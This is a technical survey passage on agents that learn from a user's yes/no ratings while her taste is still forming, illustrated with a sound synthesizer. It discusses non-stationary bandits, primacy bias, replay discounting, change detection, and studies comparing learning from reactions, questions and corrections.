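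The number of options is another limit. Yao and colleagues' first algorithm took 10,826 interactions with 100 options and a 5% target, but the synthesizer has 10²⁰ settings. Grouping the settings into five kinds of sound would make the problem manageable, but somebody would have to choose groups that match the user's taste before knowing that taste. A weighted sum of features covers far more settings, but only if the effect of one dial doesn't depend on how the others are set.

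The problem gets harder with more users. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) proves that a helper serving several people can have regret that grows in proportion to time, even when each person reliably picks what is best for them. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) avoids the difficulty of users who are still learning by assuming that the human always knows their own preference, even as it changes from round to round, and that the assistant sees the reward.

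### What carries over to deep reinforcement learning

The lower bounds apply to every algorithm, including deep networks of any size, however well trained. If a user behaves as in the accept-or-refuse model and the network receives only her yes or no, it too needs about 1/δ acceptances in the worst case. The guarantees of success require either exact counts of acceptances or a region of possible weights that the system can cut with a known margin. A network trained on ratings has neither, so these guarantees don't apply to it.

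Whether the lower bounds are relevant depends on when the user answers. In Yao and colleagues' models, she answers before she tries the item, so if she says no, she doesn't learn about it. At the synthesizer, she hears the sound first and can rate how much she enjoyed it. Her rating is then closer to a visible reward, and the wait of 1/δ need not apply.

The agent can still create the vicious circle. If she rejects one harsh, bright sound, the agent avoids similar settings, so she doesn't hear the bright sounds that might have changed her mind. Some of her ratings are also predictions, since telling the agent to "keep going that way" is partly a guess about sounds she hasn't heard. Similarly, programmers can read a suggestion from Cursor before accepting it, but may find out only later whether the code works.

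The speed limits are only an analogy for a single session. Nobody has measured g for a sound designer, and results about growth over thousands of rounds are weak evidence about what happens over 235 ratings. The time available also affects whether teaching the user is worthwhile. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) analyses a related case, in which an algorithm chooses what information a person sees, and finds that the best approach depends on how well the person learns and how much the future counts. A ten-minute session may leave little time to benefit from a better-informed user.

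Chan and colleagues' helper is an example of deep reinforcement learning, since it is a recurrent neural network, a type that carries information from one round to the next. But it learned from about 500,000 simulated sessions per strategy, and the training program had access to every reward, though the finished helper did not. A designer could train an agent for the synthesizer the same way, but would first need a realistic simulation of how people discover which sounds they like.

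*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) presents a deep learning method for training an assistant without knowing what the person wants. It rewards the assistant for increasing how much the person's actions affect what happens next. The experiments include simulated people who change their behaviour as the assistant learns. The method suits someone with an unsettled goal because it keeps more outcomes within reach, but an agent can't use it to learn which of two sounds she would prefer.

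The most practical idea to borrow is to let the user gain experience before treating her answers as evidence of a settled taste. The Co-Explorer's bonus for unfamiliar settings already helps her gain that experience, but the program also trains on the ratings she gives while exploring. Yao and colleagues' algorithm for pairs of items would instead show her the unfamiliar sounds without updating its estimate of her taste.

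## Why early ratings keep their influence

A user at the synthesizer might approve of muffled sounds for her first thirty ratings, then settle on bright ones and rate carefully from then on. There are four reasons to expect the agent to lag behind her:

1. Early ratings differ from later ones in a consistent direction, as hers do.
2. The program treats all her ratings as reports of one fixed taste.
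3. Early ratings decide which sounds she hears next, and therefore which ratings she can give.
4. The first data that a network trains on affect what it can learn later.

If all four hold, the agent's early mistakes can continue after the confusion that caused them has ended. Stored ratings and a narrow choice of sounds do lasting harm only if the early ratings were misleading, but a network's first data can harm it even if every early rating was right.

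How consistent the early ratings are probably depends on the user. The students in Ariely and colleagues' study stayed close to the first price they had considered, which is a consistent shift. Some people who used the Co-Explorer said they gave ratings without judging anything, which is closer to noise. Yao and colleagues argue that random noise is the wrong model for a user who is still learning, because her errors depend on what the system has already shown her.

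### Old ratings in the average

Take a program that judges bright sounds by their share of yeses. The user says yes to 30% of the first 100 bright sounds she hears, and to 80% of those after that. After n more ratings, the average is

(30 + 0.8n) / (100 + n),

which passes one half when n reaches 67. If the agent plays bright sounds in only 5% of rounds because their average is low, 67 ratings take about 1,340 rounds. At one rating every 2.6 seconds, that is nearly an hour.

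Neural networks have a similar problem. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity*, analyse a network that trains on a growing buffer and fits all its data before the next batch arrives. Because the network already fits the old data, only the new batch pushes the weights to change. After k batches, the new batch is just 1/k of the buffer, and its effect on the weights shrinks in proportion. If each batch is a single rating, the two-hundredth rating has a two-hundredth of the effect it would have on its own. In networks that also predict later rewards, the targets change too, but the synthesizer agent predicts only the next rating. Deep TAMER partly makes up for the shrinking effect with an extra update whenever a rating arrives.

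Early ratings also have more time to be replayed. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (Kang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for how often a learner draws each item from a buffer that grows by one item at a time. By that formula, the first thirty of 235 ratings account for 39% of all draws during the session, although they are only 13% of the data. The extra draws matter only if the network retains some of their effect, because by the end of the session every rating is equally likely to be drawn next.

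One remedy is to discount old ratings. If the program multiplies the weight of every stored rating of bright sounds by 0.98 whenever a new one arrives, the average passes one half after about 23 new ratings instead of 67. With such ratings arriving in 5% of rounds, that takes 460 rounds, or 20 minutes. But however long the user continues, the random error never falls below that of a plain average of 99 ratings, or about 4 percentage points for a yes rate of 80%. If the user's taste stayed fixed, a plain average of 1,000 ratings would have an error of about 1.3 points.

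*On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) compares discounting with a sliding window, which keeps only the latest ratings. A window with the same random error as discounting would hold the last 99 ratings of bright sounds. It would react more slowly at first, needing 40 new ratings to pass one half. After 99 new ratings, it would contain none from before the change, while discounting would still give the old ratings about 12% of the weight.

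The best discount or window length depends on how often the user's taste changes, which the designer rarely knows. For one change in 235 rounds, Garivier and Moulines' formulas give a discount of 0.984 per round or a window of 72 rounds. If the agent plays five kinds of sound equally often, that window holds only about 14 ratings of each. The formulas come from an analysis of long runs, so they are only a rough guide for one session.

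A program can also keep all the ratings until it detects a change. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2019) tests whether a change in the yes rate explains the answers much better than a constant rate does. A similar comparison gave a ratio of only 2.4 for the ten bright sounds played to the careful and careless users. With a baseline of 100 ratings, 30% of them yes, ten more ratings with eight yeses make the answers about 120 times as likely with a change as without one. After fifteen with twelve yeses, the ratio is almost 1,000.

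After the program detects a change, it can erase the old ratings and start a new estimate, which avoids the permanent noise of discounting. It can erase the ratings for one option or for all of them, and Besson and colleagues report that both versions performed well in simulations. The Co-Explorer's memory reset is a manual way to erase the ratings for all options.

Change detection works less well when a preference forms gradually. If the yes rate rises only from 30% to 40%, fifteen new ratings typically give a ratio of about 1.3, which is very weak evidence of a change. Lowering the threshold would catch smaller changes, but it would also make the program erase good ratings after a run of unusual ones that occurred by chance.

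### Sounds the user no longer hears

A program can't notice that a user has come to like bright sounds if it never plays them. Garivier and Moulines prove that this is a problem for any algorithm that does very well when tastes are fixed. Let R be an algorithm's regret over T rounds when nothing changes, and let R′ be its regret when a poor option becomes the best one for part of the time. For a wide range of cases,

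R′ ≥ C · T / R,

where C depends on the options. The best algorithms for fixed tastes keep R near log T by rarely trying poor options. Over 10,000 rounds, leaving out constants, an R of 9 means an R′ of at least 1,100. An algorithm that accepts an R of 100 could keep R′ near 100 as well.

One simulation used three options that gave rewards of 1 or 0, like yes/no ratings. The first option's chance of giving a 1 was 50%, the second's was 30% and the third's was 40%, but the third's jumped to 90% from round 3,000 to round 5,000. A standard bandit algorithm reacted quickly to the jump because it was still uncertain about the third option. But when the third option fell back to 40%, the algorithm took a very long time to return to the first. Algorithms that gave older rewards less weight, or used only a sliding window of recent ones, recovered much faster.

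Both methods also bring neglected options back. Garivier and Moulines discount every rating in every round, including ratings of options the program hasn't just played. With a discount of 0.98, the total weight of a neglected option's ratings halves in 34 rounds, so its confidence interval becomes about 40% wider. Eventually the interval is wide enough for the program to try the option again. In the earlier example, the program discounted ratings of bright sounds only when a new rating of a bright sound arrived, which would never bring back a sound it had stopped playing.

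Other algorithms schedule these trials deliberately. According to Besson and colleagues, a program should play every option about once every √(AT/Υ) rounds, where A is the number of options, T is the number of rounds and Υ is the number of changes. With five kinds of sound, 235 rounds and one change, the program would play each kind about once every 34 rounds, again ignoring constants. If the user has rejected four of the five kinds, she will hear about 27 sounds that she probably still dislikes.

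An algorithm called AdSwitch retests rejected options in bursts. It chooses a size of change to test for, Δ, and plays a rejected option about 1/Δ² times in a row. Testing for a rise of 50 percentage points takes about four plays. A rise of 10 points takes about 100, which would be more than four minutes of sounds the user has already rejected. AdSwitch therefore tests for small changes less often than large ones.

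These tests are sometimes unnecessary. If the user starts to dislike muffled sounds after discovering bright ones, her ratings of the muffled sounds will fall, and the program can detect the change from the sounds it is already playing. But if she still likes muffled sounds and would now like bright ones even more, she will keep saying yes, and her ratings won't show the change.

The Co-Explorer's bonus for unfamiliar settings doesn't solve this problem either, because a rejected region may already be familiar. After twenty visits, the bonus is only about 0.2, too little to outweigh a predicted rating near −1. A designer could make visits count for less as they age, so that the bonus for a rejected region slowly recovers.

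Playing such sounds again can also help the user, who may need to hear more of them to find out whether she likes them. In one of Yao and colleagues' simulations, the system could use up to 1,500 of 10,000 rounds to give experience to a user who was still learning her own taste, and to estimate that taste. When she started with little experience of some features, the system spent more rounds on them, but this added little regret. A real user may be less patient. Repeated exposure may also change what she likes, and then a later yes wouldn't show that her earlier no was a mistake.

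### What a network keeps from its first data

Even when the buffer contains the right ratings, the network may not learn well from them. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that agents can fit their first experiences so closely that they learn poorly from later ones. They named this the primacy bias, after the human tendency to give first impressions too much weight.

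In an extreme test, a simulated four-legged robot collected 100 steps of experience, and the program made 100,000 updates to its networks on those steps alone. Training then continued as usual, with one update per step. After almost a million more steps, the robot still hadn't recovered.

In a second experiment, Nikishin and colleagues tested whether the network or its data was at fault. They trained the robot with nine updates per step, which made it perform badly, then gave everything it had recorded to a new agent with fresh networks. The new agent learned quickly, so the failing agent had collected good enough data but couldn't learn from them. This suggests that narrow experience doesn't cause every such failure, at least in a simulator that returns a reward for every step. The synthesizer's buffer, by contrast, contains ratings only of sounds the user has heard.

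The remedy was to reset the networks periodically. The program replaced the weights of the last few layers, or of the whole network, with random ones, kept the buffer and continued training. Nikishin and colleagues tried this with three algorithms, tuning each one separately with and without resets. The average score, leaving out the best and worst quarters, rose by 26% for the algorithm that played Atari games and by 31% and 34% for the two that controlled simulated robots. Resets helped most when the learner reused its data heavily. At 32 updates per step, they more than doubled the score of one robot algorithm. On some tasks, such as making a simulated cheetah run, they made little difference.

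The earlier paper *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Igl, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to the case of misleading ratings. Igl and colleagues trained a network to recognise objects in photographs and altered the data during the first 1,000 of 2,500 passes. They phased out the alterations, so the last 1,500 passes used all the photographs with correct labels.

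| Training data at the start | Final error on new photographs |
|---|---|
| All photographs, correct labels | 14.8% |
| Random labels, drawn again on every pass | 16.8% |
| Wrong labels that stayed the same until corrected | 19.2% |
| Correct labels, but few photographs | 23.4% |

All four networks had a final error of about 0.2% on their training photographs, so the damage showed only on new photographs. Reusing a small set of correct examples gave the worst result. A program that trains repeatedly on a user's first few ratings does much the same thing, even if the user meant every rating.

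The other two rows don't correspond neatly to random and systematic error. When a user presses the wrong button, the wrong rating stays in the replay buffer and is just as wrong each time the learner draws it, so it resembles the third row. The wrong labels in that row also had no pattern, whereas errors caused by a liking for muffled sounds do.

Igl and colleagues varied how many of the early labels were wrong. When nearly all were wrong, the network learned almost nothing useful at first but later recovered well. It ended up worse when the early data had taught it something partly useful. They suggest that a network reuses its existing features if they work reasonably well, instead of learning better ones. If so, sensible ratings from a user whose preferences are still forming could do more lasting harm than random ones.

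Continuing training from existing weights is called a warm start, and Ash and Adams studied the problems it causes in 2020. A broader term for such problems is loss of plasticity, which Wu and colleagues, citing Dohare and colleagues (2024), describe as a gradual loss of the ability to adapt to new data or tasks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists three mechanisms, which don't always occur together: units that stop responding, weights that grow too large, and internal features that become redundant. It also reports a 2024 finding that standard networks lose all plasticity within a few million updates when their tasks keep changing.

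Researchers still disagree about the cause of this problem. *AltNet* (2025) describes it as unknown, while Wu and colleagues attribute it to redundant features and the shrinking influence of new data. Their remedy makes the learner sample recent data more often, which improved results on Atari games and simulated robots.

Kang and colleagues found that resets alone weren't enough, because the learner still drew old data more often than new data. They kept the resets, but also made the learner draw old data less often and grew its networks during training. In two tests with simulated robots, this combination raised final scores by 53% and 27% over resets alone. Part of the gain came from the growing networks, so these figures overstate the effect of forgetting old data. *Fisher-Guided Selective Forgetting* (2025) also argues that the buffer reinforces early experiences that may be misleading.

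All these experiments used rewards from a game or simulator, or labels from a dataset. None used ratings from a person, so they don't show how strong the primacy bias is in an agent that learns from yes/no ratings.

This effect may be weaker in a short session. Deep TAMER's network made fewer than 3,000 updates on about 1,000 ratings in 15 minutes, or roughly three updates per rating, while the robot in the extreme test had 1,000 updates for every step of experience. But a program could get much closer to that ratio if it kept training while the user listened. At 100 updates a second, it would make about 6,000 updates in the first minute, on 23 ratings.

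Resetting a network also relies on the stored data still being accurate. A record of how a simulated robot fell over stays accurate throughout training, but a user's taste may change after she says yes to a muffled sound. If it does, a reset network that trains on the same buffer will learn her old taste again. A program for a user whose taste changes would have to change the buffer as well as the network.

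Igl and colleagues' remedy has the same limitation. They periodically train a fresh network to copy the old network's outputs, which removes the damage from early training. In the photograph experiment, the copy did as well on new photographs as a network that had trained on correct data throughout. But if the old network still predicts a yes for muffled sounds, the copy will too.

The choice of which network to reset also matters. In *Mind the Model, Not the Agent*, Qiao, Lyu and Li (2023) studied agents that learn a model of their environment and practise inside it. Resetting the model improved results, while resetting the agent made them worse. A reward model has a similar role for an agent that practises on predicted ratings, so it may be the better network to reset, though Qiao, Lyu and Li didn't test this.

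A full reset is disruptive for someone using the agent. *AltNet* notes that performance drops sharply after each reset, and Nikishin and colleagues' robots took a few thousand steps to recover. For a user at the synthesizer, the agent would suddenly forget everything she had taught it. The program could avoid this by training the new network in the background and switching to it when it was ready, much as Suhr and Artzi replaced their agent between rounds of the card game.

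### When forgetting wastes data

If early ratings are merely noisy, forgetting them throws away scarce data. Suppose a user rates 235 sounds in a session, and a fifth of them, 47, are bright. Six of the bright sounds are among her first thirty ratings, and she says yes to 80% of the other 41. The typical error in the program's estimate of her current yes rate for bright sounds then depends on how she rated the first six.

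| Yes rate for the first six bright sounds | Error if the program keeps them | Error if it drops them |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.8 points | 6.2 points |
| 70% | 6.1 points | 6.2 points |
| 30% | 8.7 points | 6.2 points |

Dropping the six ratings does little harm when they were accurate and helps a good deal when they were badly misleading. Dropping them starts to help at a difference of about 14 percentage points, so a designer who expects a smaller shift should keep the early ratings.

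The drawback is greater if the program keeps forgetting throughout the session. The next table compares several ways of sampling from a buffer of 235 ratings. The right-hand column gives the number of equally weighted ratings that would have the same random error.

| How the learner draws ratings | Share of draws from the first thirty | Worth this many ratings |
|---|---|---|
| All equally often | 12.8% | 235 |
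| All except the first thirty | 0% | 205 |
| Weight falls in a straight line to a minimum of 0.1 | 2.6% | 180 |
| Weight falls by 2% per rating to a minimum of 0.1 | 5.3% | 124 |
| Weight falls by 2% per rating with no minimum | 0.7% | 97 |
| Only the last 100 | 0% | 100 |

The straight line, which spreads the decline over the whole session, follows Wu and colleagues' method. The 2% decline with a minimum follows the method of Kang and colleagues, who added the minimum because old data otherwise practically disappeared from the buffer, which could harm the final result. Their own weights fall by only 0.001% per step. That rate is meant for buffers of up to a million steps and would have almost no effect over 235 ratings.

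Nikishin and colleagues also found that emptying the buffer at every reset greatly reduced performance. Forgetting helps least in a case like this, where the stored data remain accurate. In the Deep TAMER study, discarding the ratings from practice was acceptable because the trainers went on to give about 1,000 more.

Dropping the first thirty ratings loses an eighth of the data, while a steady 2% discount loses more than half of the ratings' value. But a single cut works only if it is made at the right point. If the user didn't settle on bright sounds until her ninetieth rating, cutting the first thirty would leave sixty misleading ratings in the buffer at full weight.

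## When to learn from a reaction, and when to wait or ask

A program can decide what to do with each reaction as it arrives, instead of removing early ratings afterwards. It can skip a reaction that seems unclear, ask the user a question before acting, or keep an estimate of her taste outside the network, where a correction takes effect at once. Several groups tested these options in 2026, mostly on simulated users with definite preferences.

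### Learning overnight from the day's reactions

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studies a small language model that works during the day and trains at night. In most experiments, the model shopped in WebShop, a simulated online store. Each day it received 30 requests, such as one for men's loafers in size 6.5 under $60, and had up to 15 steps per request to find and buy a matching product. A simulated user then reacted, usually in words. A component called the judge picked the attempts that were good enough to learn from, and the model trained to imitate them that night. Kongsilp ran 127 simulated "lives", some as long as a year.

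The lives differed mainly in their judge. Kongsilp measured progress with 50 requests the model never trained on, scored from 0 to 100. The model started at 13. With a judge that had access to the true outcome, it rose to 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, it reached 55 by day 7 but fell to 27 by day 14. Also showing it the user's reaction didn't help. In a year-long test, five such lives peaked at an average of 52 and ended the year at 5.

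These scores mostly reflect one simple skill, completing the purchase. At first the model bought something in only 19% of the test tasks. After two weeks of ratings based on the true outcome, it bought something in 99%, but the products matched the requests no better than before. In the lives that collapsed, the model had stopped buying anything.

### When the user is only being polite

Kongsilp then trained a separate network to score the shopping model based on the user's reactions. This network stayed frozen during each life, so the shopping model couldn't change how it was scored. An early version scored only how satisfied the user seemed, so it could give a high score to a polite reaction after a failure. In the loafers case, the model bought nothing, and the user thanked it warmly for trying and left. The network gave this reaction the top score with a confidence of 0.92, so the program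 trained the model to repeat that attempt.

In three of the five lives with this reader, the agent learned from one, two or three such reactions on the first night. Its score fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered. A bigger reader might not solve the problem, because the much larger model that labelled the training reactions mistook half of the politely unhappy ones for approval.

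The next version therefore checks whether a reaction is a verdict at all before scoring it:

1. Estimate the probability that the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Thanks for the effort, sarcasm, silence and moving on without comment don't count. If the probability is below 0.80, learn nothing.
2. Score the attempt as 100 (exactly right), 80 (acceptable), 20 (one part wrong) or 0 (wrong). If the reader's confidence in the score is below 0.70, learn nothing.
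3. Turn a 100 into a full lesson and an 80 into a lesson with half the weight. After a 20 or a 0, let the model try again, and use the second attempt as a lesson if the user approves of it.

On 2,622 recorded reactions, the new reader mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the old one. But it missed more real approval, accepting 59% of plain statements of satisfaction, compared with 70% for the old reader.

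| Judge | Score on day 14 | Score on day 60 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | about 63 | about 62 |
| Reader that first checks for a clear verdict | 53–60 in four lives, 0 in one | 9–22 in four lives, 0 in one |
| Reader that only scores | 55 and 57 in two lives, 0–3 in three | – |

A small error rate matters a lot on the first night because an untrained model nearly always fails. It buys nothing for about 24 of its 30 requests, and the simulated user gives up about half of those times. At an error rate of 15.8%, these twelve give-ups produce about two false lessons. At 1.0%, they produce about one every eight first nights. One of the new reader's five lives learned from a give-up that night, and it was the one that ended at 0.

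Across all versions of the reader, the agent learned from a failure on the first night in seven of 20 lives, and six of those seven ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, one never learned anything and ended at 6, and the rest ended at 28 or higher. The agent has so few lessons at the start that one bad lesson can make up most of a night's training.

### Good lessons, but too few

The four surviving runs declined, although only 2% to 10% of their lessons were failures. They received only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 with the judge that had the true outcome. The reader accepted just 10% to 13% of the model's good attempts.

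Kongsilp does not settle the cause of the fading but proposes a simple test: limit the judge with the true outcome to two lessons a day. One possible cause is repetition. Each night the program also trains on recent lessons, and its store holds about 40 to 50 of them. At 20 lessons a day, a lesson stays in the store for about two days, but at two a day it stays for about three weeks, so the model keeps training on the same few purchases. In Igl and colleagues' photograph experiment, reusing a small set of correct examples did more damage than wrong labels.

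The evidence has other limits. Kongsilp wrote the simulated shopper and built the final reader after seeing the earlier one fail. The guide for labelling the final reader's training data includes an example almost identical to the loafers reaction. The models were small and learned by imitating accepted attempts and from pairs of better and worse attempts, without reinforcement learning in the usual sense. A deep reinforcement learning agent also learns directly from every "no", so it might recover more easily from a mistaken "yes".

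### A sincere yes from someone who can't tell

Kongsilp also tested the final reader in τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service. The model had to change bookings and orders in a database that the customer couldn't see. Customers often sincerely thanked the model for work it hadn't done, and the reader correctly classified their thanks as approval. As a result, 80% of the lessons were failures.

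The larger of two models completed 23% of its test tasks at the start and 4% after 30 days of learning from the reader's judgments. Bad lessons may not explain the whole drop, because the model's score also fell, to 13%, when it learned from the true outcomes. About three quarters of the lessons from true outcomes came from airline tasks, where the model improved while getting worse at retail and telephone support. The effect of the bad lessons is clearest in the airline tasks, where the model completed 35% after learning from the true outcomes and 2% after learning from the reader's judgments.

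A user whose preference is still forming is in a similar position to these customers. Her early yes to a muffled sound is sincere, and it is right to treat it as a clear verdict. Skipping unclear reactions removes clicks and polite responses from the data, but it keeps sincere ratings that she will later take back.

A program with two buttons also receives no words from the user, but a third button could provide some of the same information. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) recommends letting people mark an answer as tentative or "not sure", and giving such answers a different role in later decisions. This would help with users who know they are unsure, but not with the user who likes muffled sounds, because she feels sure and would still press yes.

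### Questions before acting and corrections afterwards

By asking a question before it acts, an agent can avoid a mistake that the user would otherwise have to correct afterwards. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) compared asking first with learning from corrections, using an agent built on GPT-4o. The agent keeps short notes about each user, such as a favourite drink, in a memory outside the network's weights. It worked for 40 simulated people in household tasks and for 20 in an online shop.

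The agent first went through a set of tasks repeatedly to learn each user's preferences. The researchers then tested it without feedback, changed every user's preferences, let it work through the same tasks again, and tested it a second time. The table shows the percentage of test tasks it completed correctly.

| Agent | Household, before the change | Household, after | Shopping, before the change | Shopping, after |
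|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

On the first pass, the agents that could ask questions did much better than the others. The agent that received only corrections made many early mistakes but improved steeply. After the preferences changed, both agents that received corrections improved quickly, and their success curves nearly overlapped. The agent that could only ask questions hardly improved. In the household tasks, it kept doing worse than the agent with no memory because its notes now pointed to the wrong choice.

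The agent could have asked again, but it rarely did, because it no longer treated a request as ambiguous once its notes contained an answer. Its old notes did less harm in the shop than in the household tasks, perhaps because the researchers had reshuffled the shop preferences at random but reversed the household ones.

Liang and colleagues also prove that an agent needs corrections when preferences change. Suppose there are two actions, and the right one switches once, at a random point in 235 rounds. If nothing the agent observes reveals the switch, it makes at least about 59 mistakes on average, whatever its strategy. If its first mistake after the switch brings a correction that identifies the right action, it makes only that one mistake. Questions help when the agent doesn't know a preference that stays fixed. Each well-chosen question with m possible answers divides the chance of a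 mistake by at least m, so three yes/no questions leave a chance of at most one in eight.

The proof assumes truthful answers and informative corrections. In one test, a simulated person said they used to like herbal tea but now preferred coffee. A "no" at the synthesizer is much less informative, since it rules out only one of the agent's twenty moves and doesn't show whether the user has changed her mind.

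Corrections still suit an undecided user better than advance questions, because she has something concrete to react to. But when an agent's memory is easy to correct, a mistaken correction also takes effect at once. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a confused user could give wrong feedback and that their agent has no method for handling contradictions.

### Questions the user can't answer yet

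The simulated people in that study always knew what they wanted. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) examines what happens when users don't. It divides product features into three kinds. People can state a preference about a search feature, such as price, as soon as they are asked. They need to see examples before they can state one about an experience feature, and they need an explanation first for a credence feature, such as the difference between two fabrics.

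They tested this with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could answer a question or first ask for examples or an explanation. Nobody answered all ten questions outright. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. Any stated preference counted as a success, so the study doesn't show whether these preferences would last or lead to a better choice of sweater.

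Brightness would be an experience feature for many synthesizer users. If the program asks "Do you like bright sounds?" before playing any, they may still answer, and they can't use the yes and no buttons to ask for an example. Their answer could also influence their later ones, as the first price did for the students in Ariely and colleagues' experiments. It would be better to ask by playing sounds, for example the same note at three filter settings.

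Current language models often fail to give users this kind of help. In a simulated shop built by Saracay and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when given a full list of preferences. When it had five turns with a simulated user who had formed only a few preferences, the two together chose the right item 27.6% of the time. Some failures came from poor product descriptions. In others, the right item was on the final list, but the user hadn't learned enough to recognise it.

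These simulated users are easier to help than many real ones, because a single example or explanation is enough and they never change their minds. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) also assumes that users keep every preference they discover, and that the assistant can reveal only preferences they were already disposed to have. But in the study of social media feeds, participants often adopted or edited the system's suggestions, so the suggestions helped shape what they asked for. Any set of example sounds could also shape what users ask for.

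### Keeping an estimate outside the network

A program that has learned how preferences usually go together can infer more from each answer. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPE, a system that learns these patterns from other users' complete preference profiles. For a new user, CAPE starts from the population's preferences, asks five questions, and updates its estimate after each answer. It then passes the estimated profile to a language model, which writes a response for that user.

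The same idea can be applied to sounds. Say that 60% of earlier users preferred muffled sounds and 40% preferred bright ones, and that people say yes to 80% of the kind they prefer and 20% of the other kind. If a new user says yes to a bright sound, the probability that she prefers bright sounds rises from 40% to

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 73%.

If the earlier users who liked bright sounds also tended to like short ones, the program can now expect her to like short sounds too, without asking.

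Bose and colleagues argue that this is much easier to learn than a questioning strategy trained by reinforcement learning. With 15 possible questions, there are 360,360 ways to ask five of them in order. A reinforcement learner tries one sequence and gets a single score at the end, such as 0.7, which doesn't show which questions helped. A complete profile gives a separate answer for each preference. They conclude that the data needed for reinforcement learning can grow exponentially with the number of questions, while the data needed for CAPE's estimate doesn't depend on that number. A network that generalizes between similar sequences would probably need less data than this suggests, but it would still have to learn from a single score per sequence.

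That point supports rating each sound separately. When a user says yes after a single move, the synthesizer agent knows which move the user liked. With only a thumbs-up at the end of a long session, it would have the same problem as the reinforcement learner.

Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on medical, mathematical, social and everyday questions, with simulated users who wanted different styles of explanation. They scored each method on a scale where 0% was a generic response and 100% was a response based on the user's full profile. CAPE averaged 80.8%, compared with 68.5% for a language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions. That model needed 2.5 to more than 15 times as many questions to match CAPE's score, and on the mathematical problems it asked every user the same questions. CAPE's estimate used about 12,000 parameters, while the language model had 8 billion.

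Most of CAPE's advantage came from knowing the population. Simply assuming that every user had average preferences scored 75.5% without any questions, so the five questions added only about five percentage points. Choosing them carefully saved about one question compared with choosing at random. Asking can also make responses worse. In tests with *PrefDisco* (2025), the benchmark that supplied these users, when language models tried to find out a user's preferences, the response fit the user worse than a generic one 29% of the time.

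CAPE and the reinforcement learner received the same profiles in different forms, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning is unsuitable for choosing questions. Bose and colleagues suggest a fairer test in which the reinforcement learner uses CAPE's estimate and gets a reward after every question.

CAPE is of limited use to someone who doesn't yet know what she wants. Bose and colleagues say it doesn't help users form new preferences, and they didn't test it with inconsistent or changing answers. It also needs complete profiles from many other people, which a maker of synthesizers is unlikely to have. If a sound designer wants something unusual, the population average could steer her away from it.

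An estimate outside the network doesn't automatically discount early answers either. In the example with muffled and bright sounds, five early noes to bright sounds make it about 1,500 times as likely that the user prefers muffled ones. Five later yeses only bring the estimate back to its starting point of 60% to 40%, and only a sixth makes it favour bright sounds. But the program can change a separate estimate instantly. If it detects a change of taste, it can return the estimate to the population's preferences and start again, whereas a network would need a reset and further training.

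### Letting the user listen first

None of these methods makes sure that the user has heard a range of sounds before her ratings count. A program could do this by playing thirty varied sounds at the start and not learning from her reactions to them. At the pilot's pace, this would take 78 seconds.

This would use as many ratings as dropping the first thirty afterwards. But the program would choose the opening sounds in advance, so the user would keep hearing bright ones even if she rejected the first. Yao and colleagues' preparation phase follows a similar principle.

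A deep reinforcement learning agent trained on yes/no ratings can start learning at once or after a trial period, but no experiment appears to have compared the two. Warnell and colleagues' trainers all practised first, so that study doesn't compare the two options either.

The closest test comes from hearing aids, some of which learn from their wearer's adjustments, so that someone who keeps turning down the volume in noisy places eventually no longer has to. There is good reason to delay this learning, because a device that learns from the first day could settle on a volume that its wearer would later find too low. In an earlier study by Mueller and Powers, new wearers found soft sounds too loud on the first day, but their ratings were nearly normal after eight weeks.

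Palmer (2012), in *Siemens Expert Series*, describes an experiment with 36 people who had never worn hearing aids. For half of them, the hearing aids learned from their adjustments for eight weeks. The other half wore the hearing aids for four weeks before the learning began. Neither the participants nor the audiologists who tested them knew what the study was comparing. At the end, the group whose hearing aids had learned from the start had turned the sound down further. The groups didn't differ in how well they understood speech in noise or in how satisfied they were.

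*When is the Best Time to Activate the 'Training' Feature* (Ricketts and Mueller, 2014) reports that an index of how much soft speech a listener can hear fell by about 4% in the group that trained the device for two months and by about 2% in the group that trained it for one. Both groups therefore turned the sound down at about the same monthly rate, as one would expect if the waiting period had made no difference. About two thirds of each group preferred their trained settings to the original ones.

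Palmer chose these periods to match the time that clinics have, but they leave the main question unanswered. The manufacturer also helped fund the research and supplied the devices. Turning a volume control is more informative than pressing yes or no, because it shows the direction and size of the change a person wants.

Other studies of hearing aids suggest that the starting point of a trial period influences the settings people choose. Mueller, Hornsby and Weber (2008) had each participant train a device from two different starting volumes. According to Palmer, people who started louder also ended louder. In another study, participants trained a device, had it reset and trained it again, and the two results were within 2 decibels of each other. So people's adjustments can be consistent and still depend on where they started. The first sounds in a trial period could also affect a user's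 later ratings, so it would be sensible to vary them widely and play them in random order.

A better test for the synthesizer would have every user first rate the same thirty varied sounds. The program would learn from these ratings for a random half of the users and ignore them for the other half. Both groups would then give another 205 ratings. Since everyone would have heard the same opening sounds, any difference at the end would come from what the program did with the early ratings. A blind comparison of the final sounds the next day would show whether users still liked what their agents had learned.

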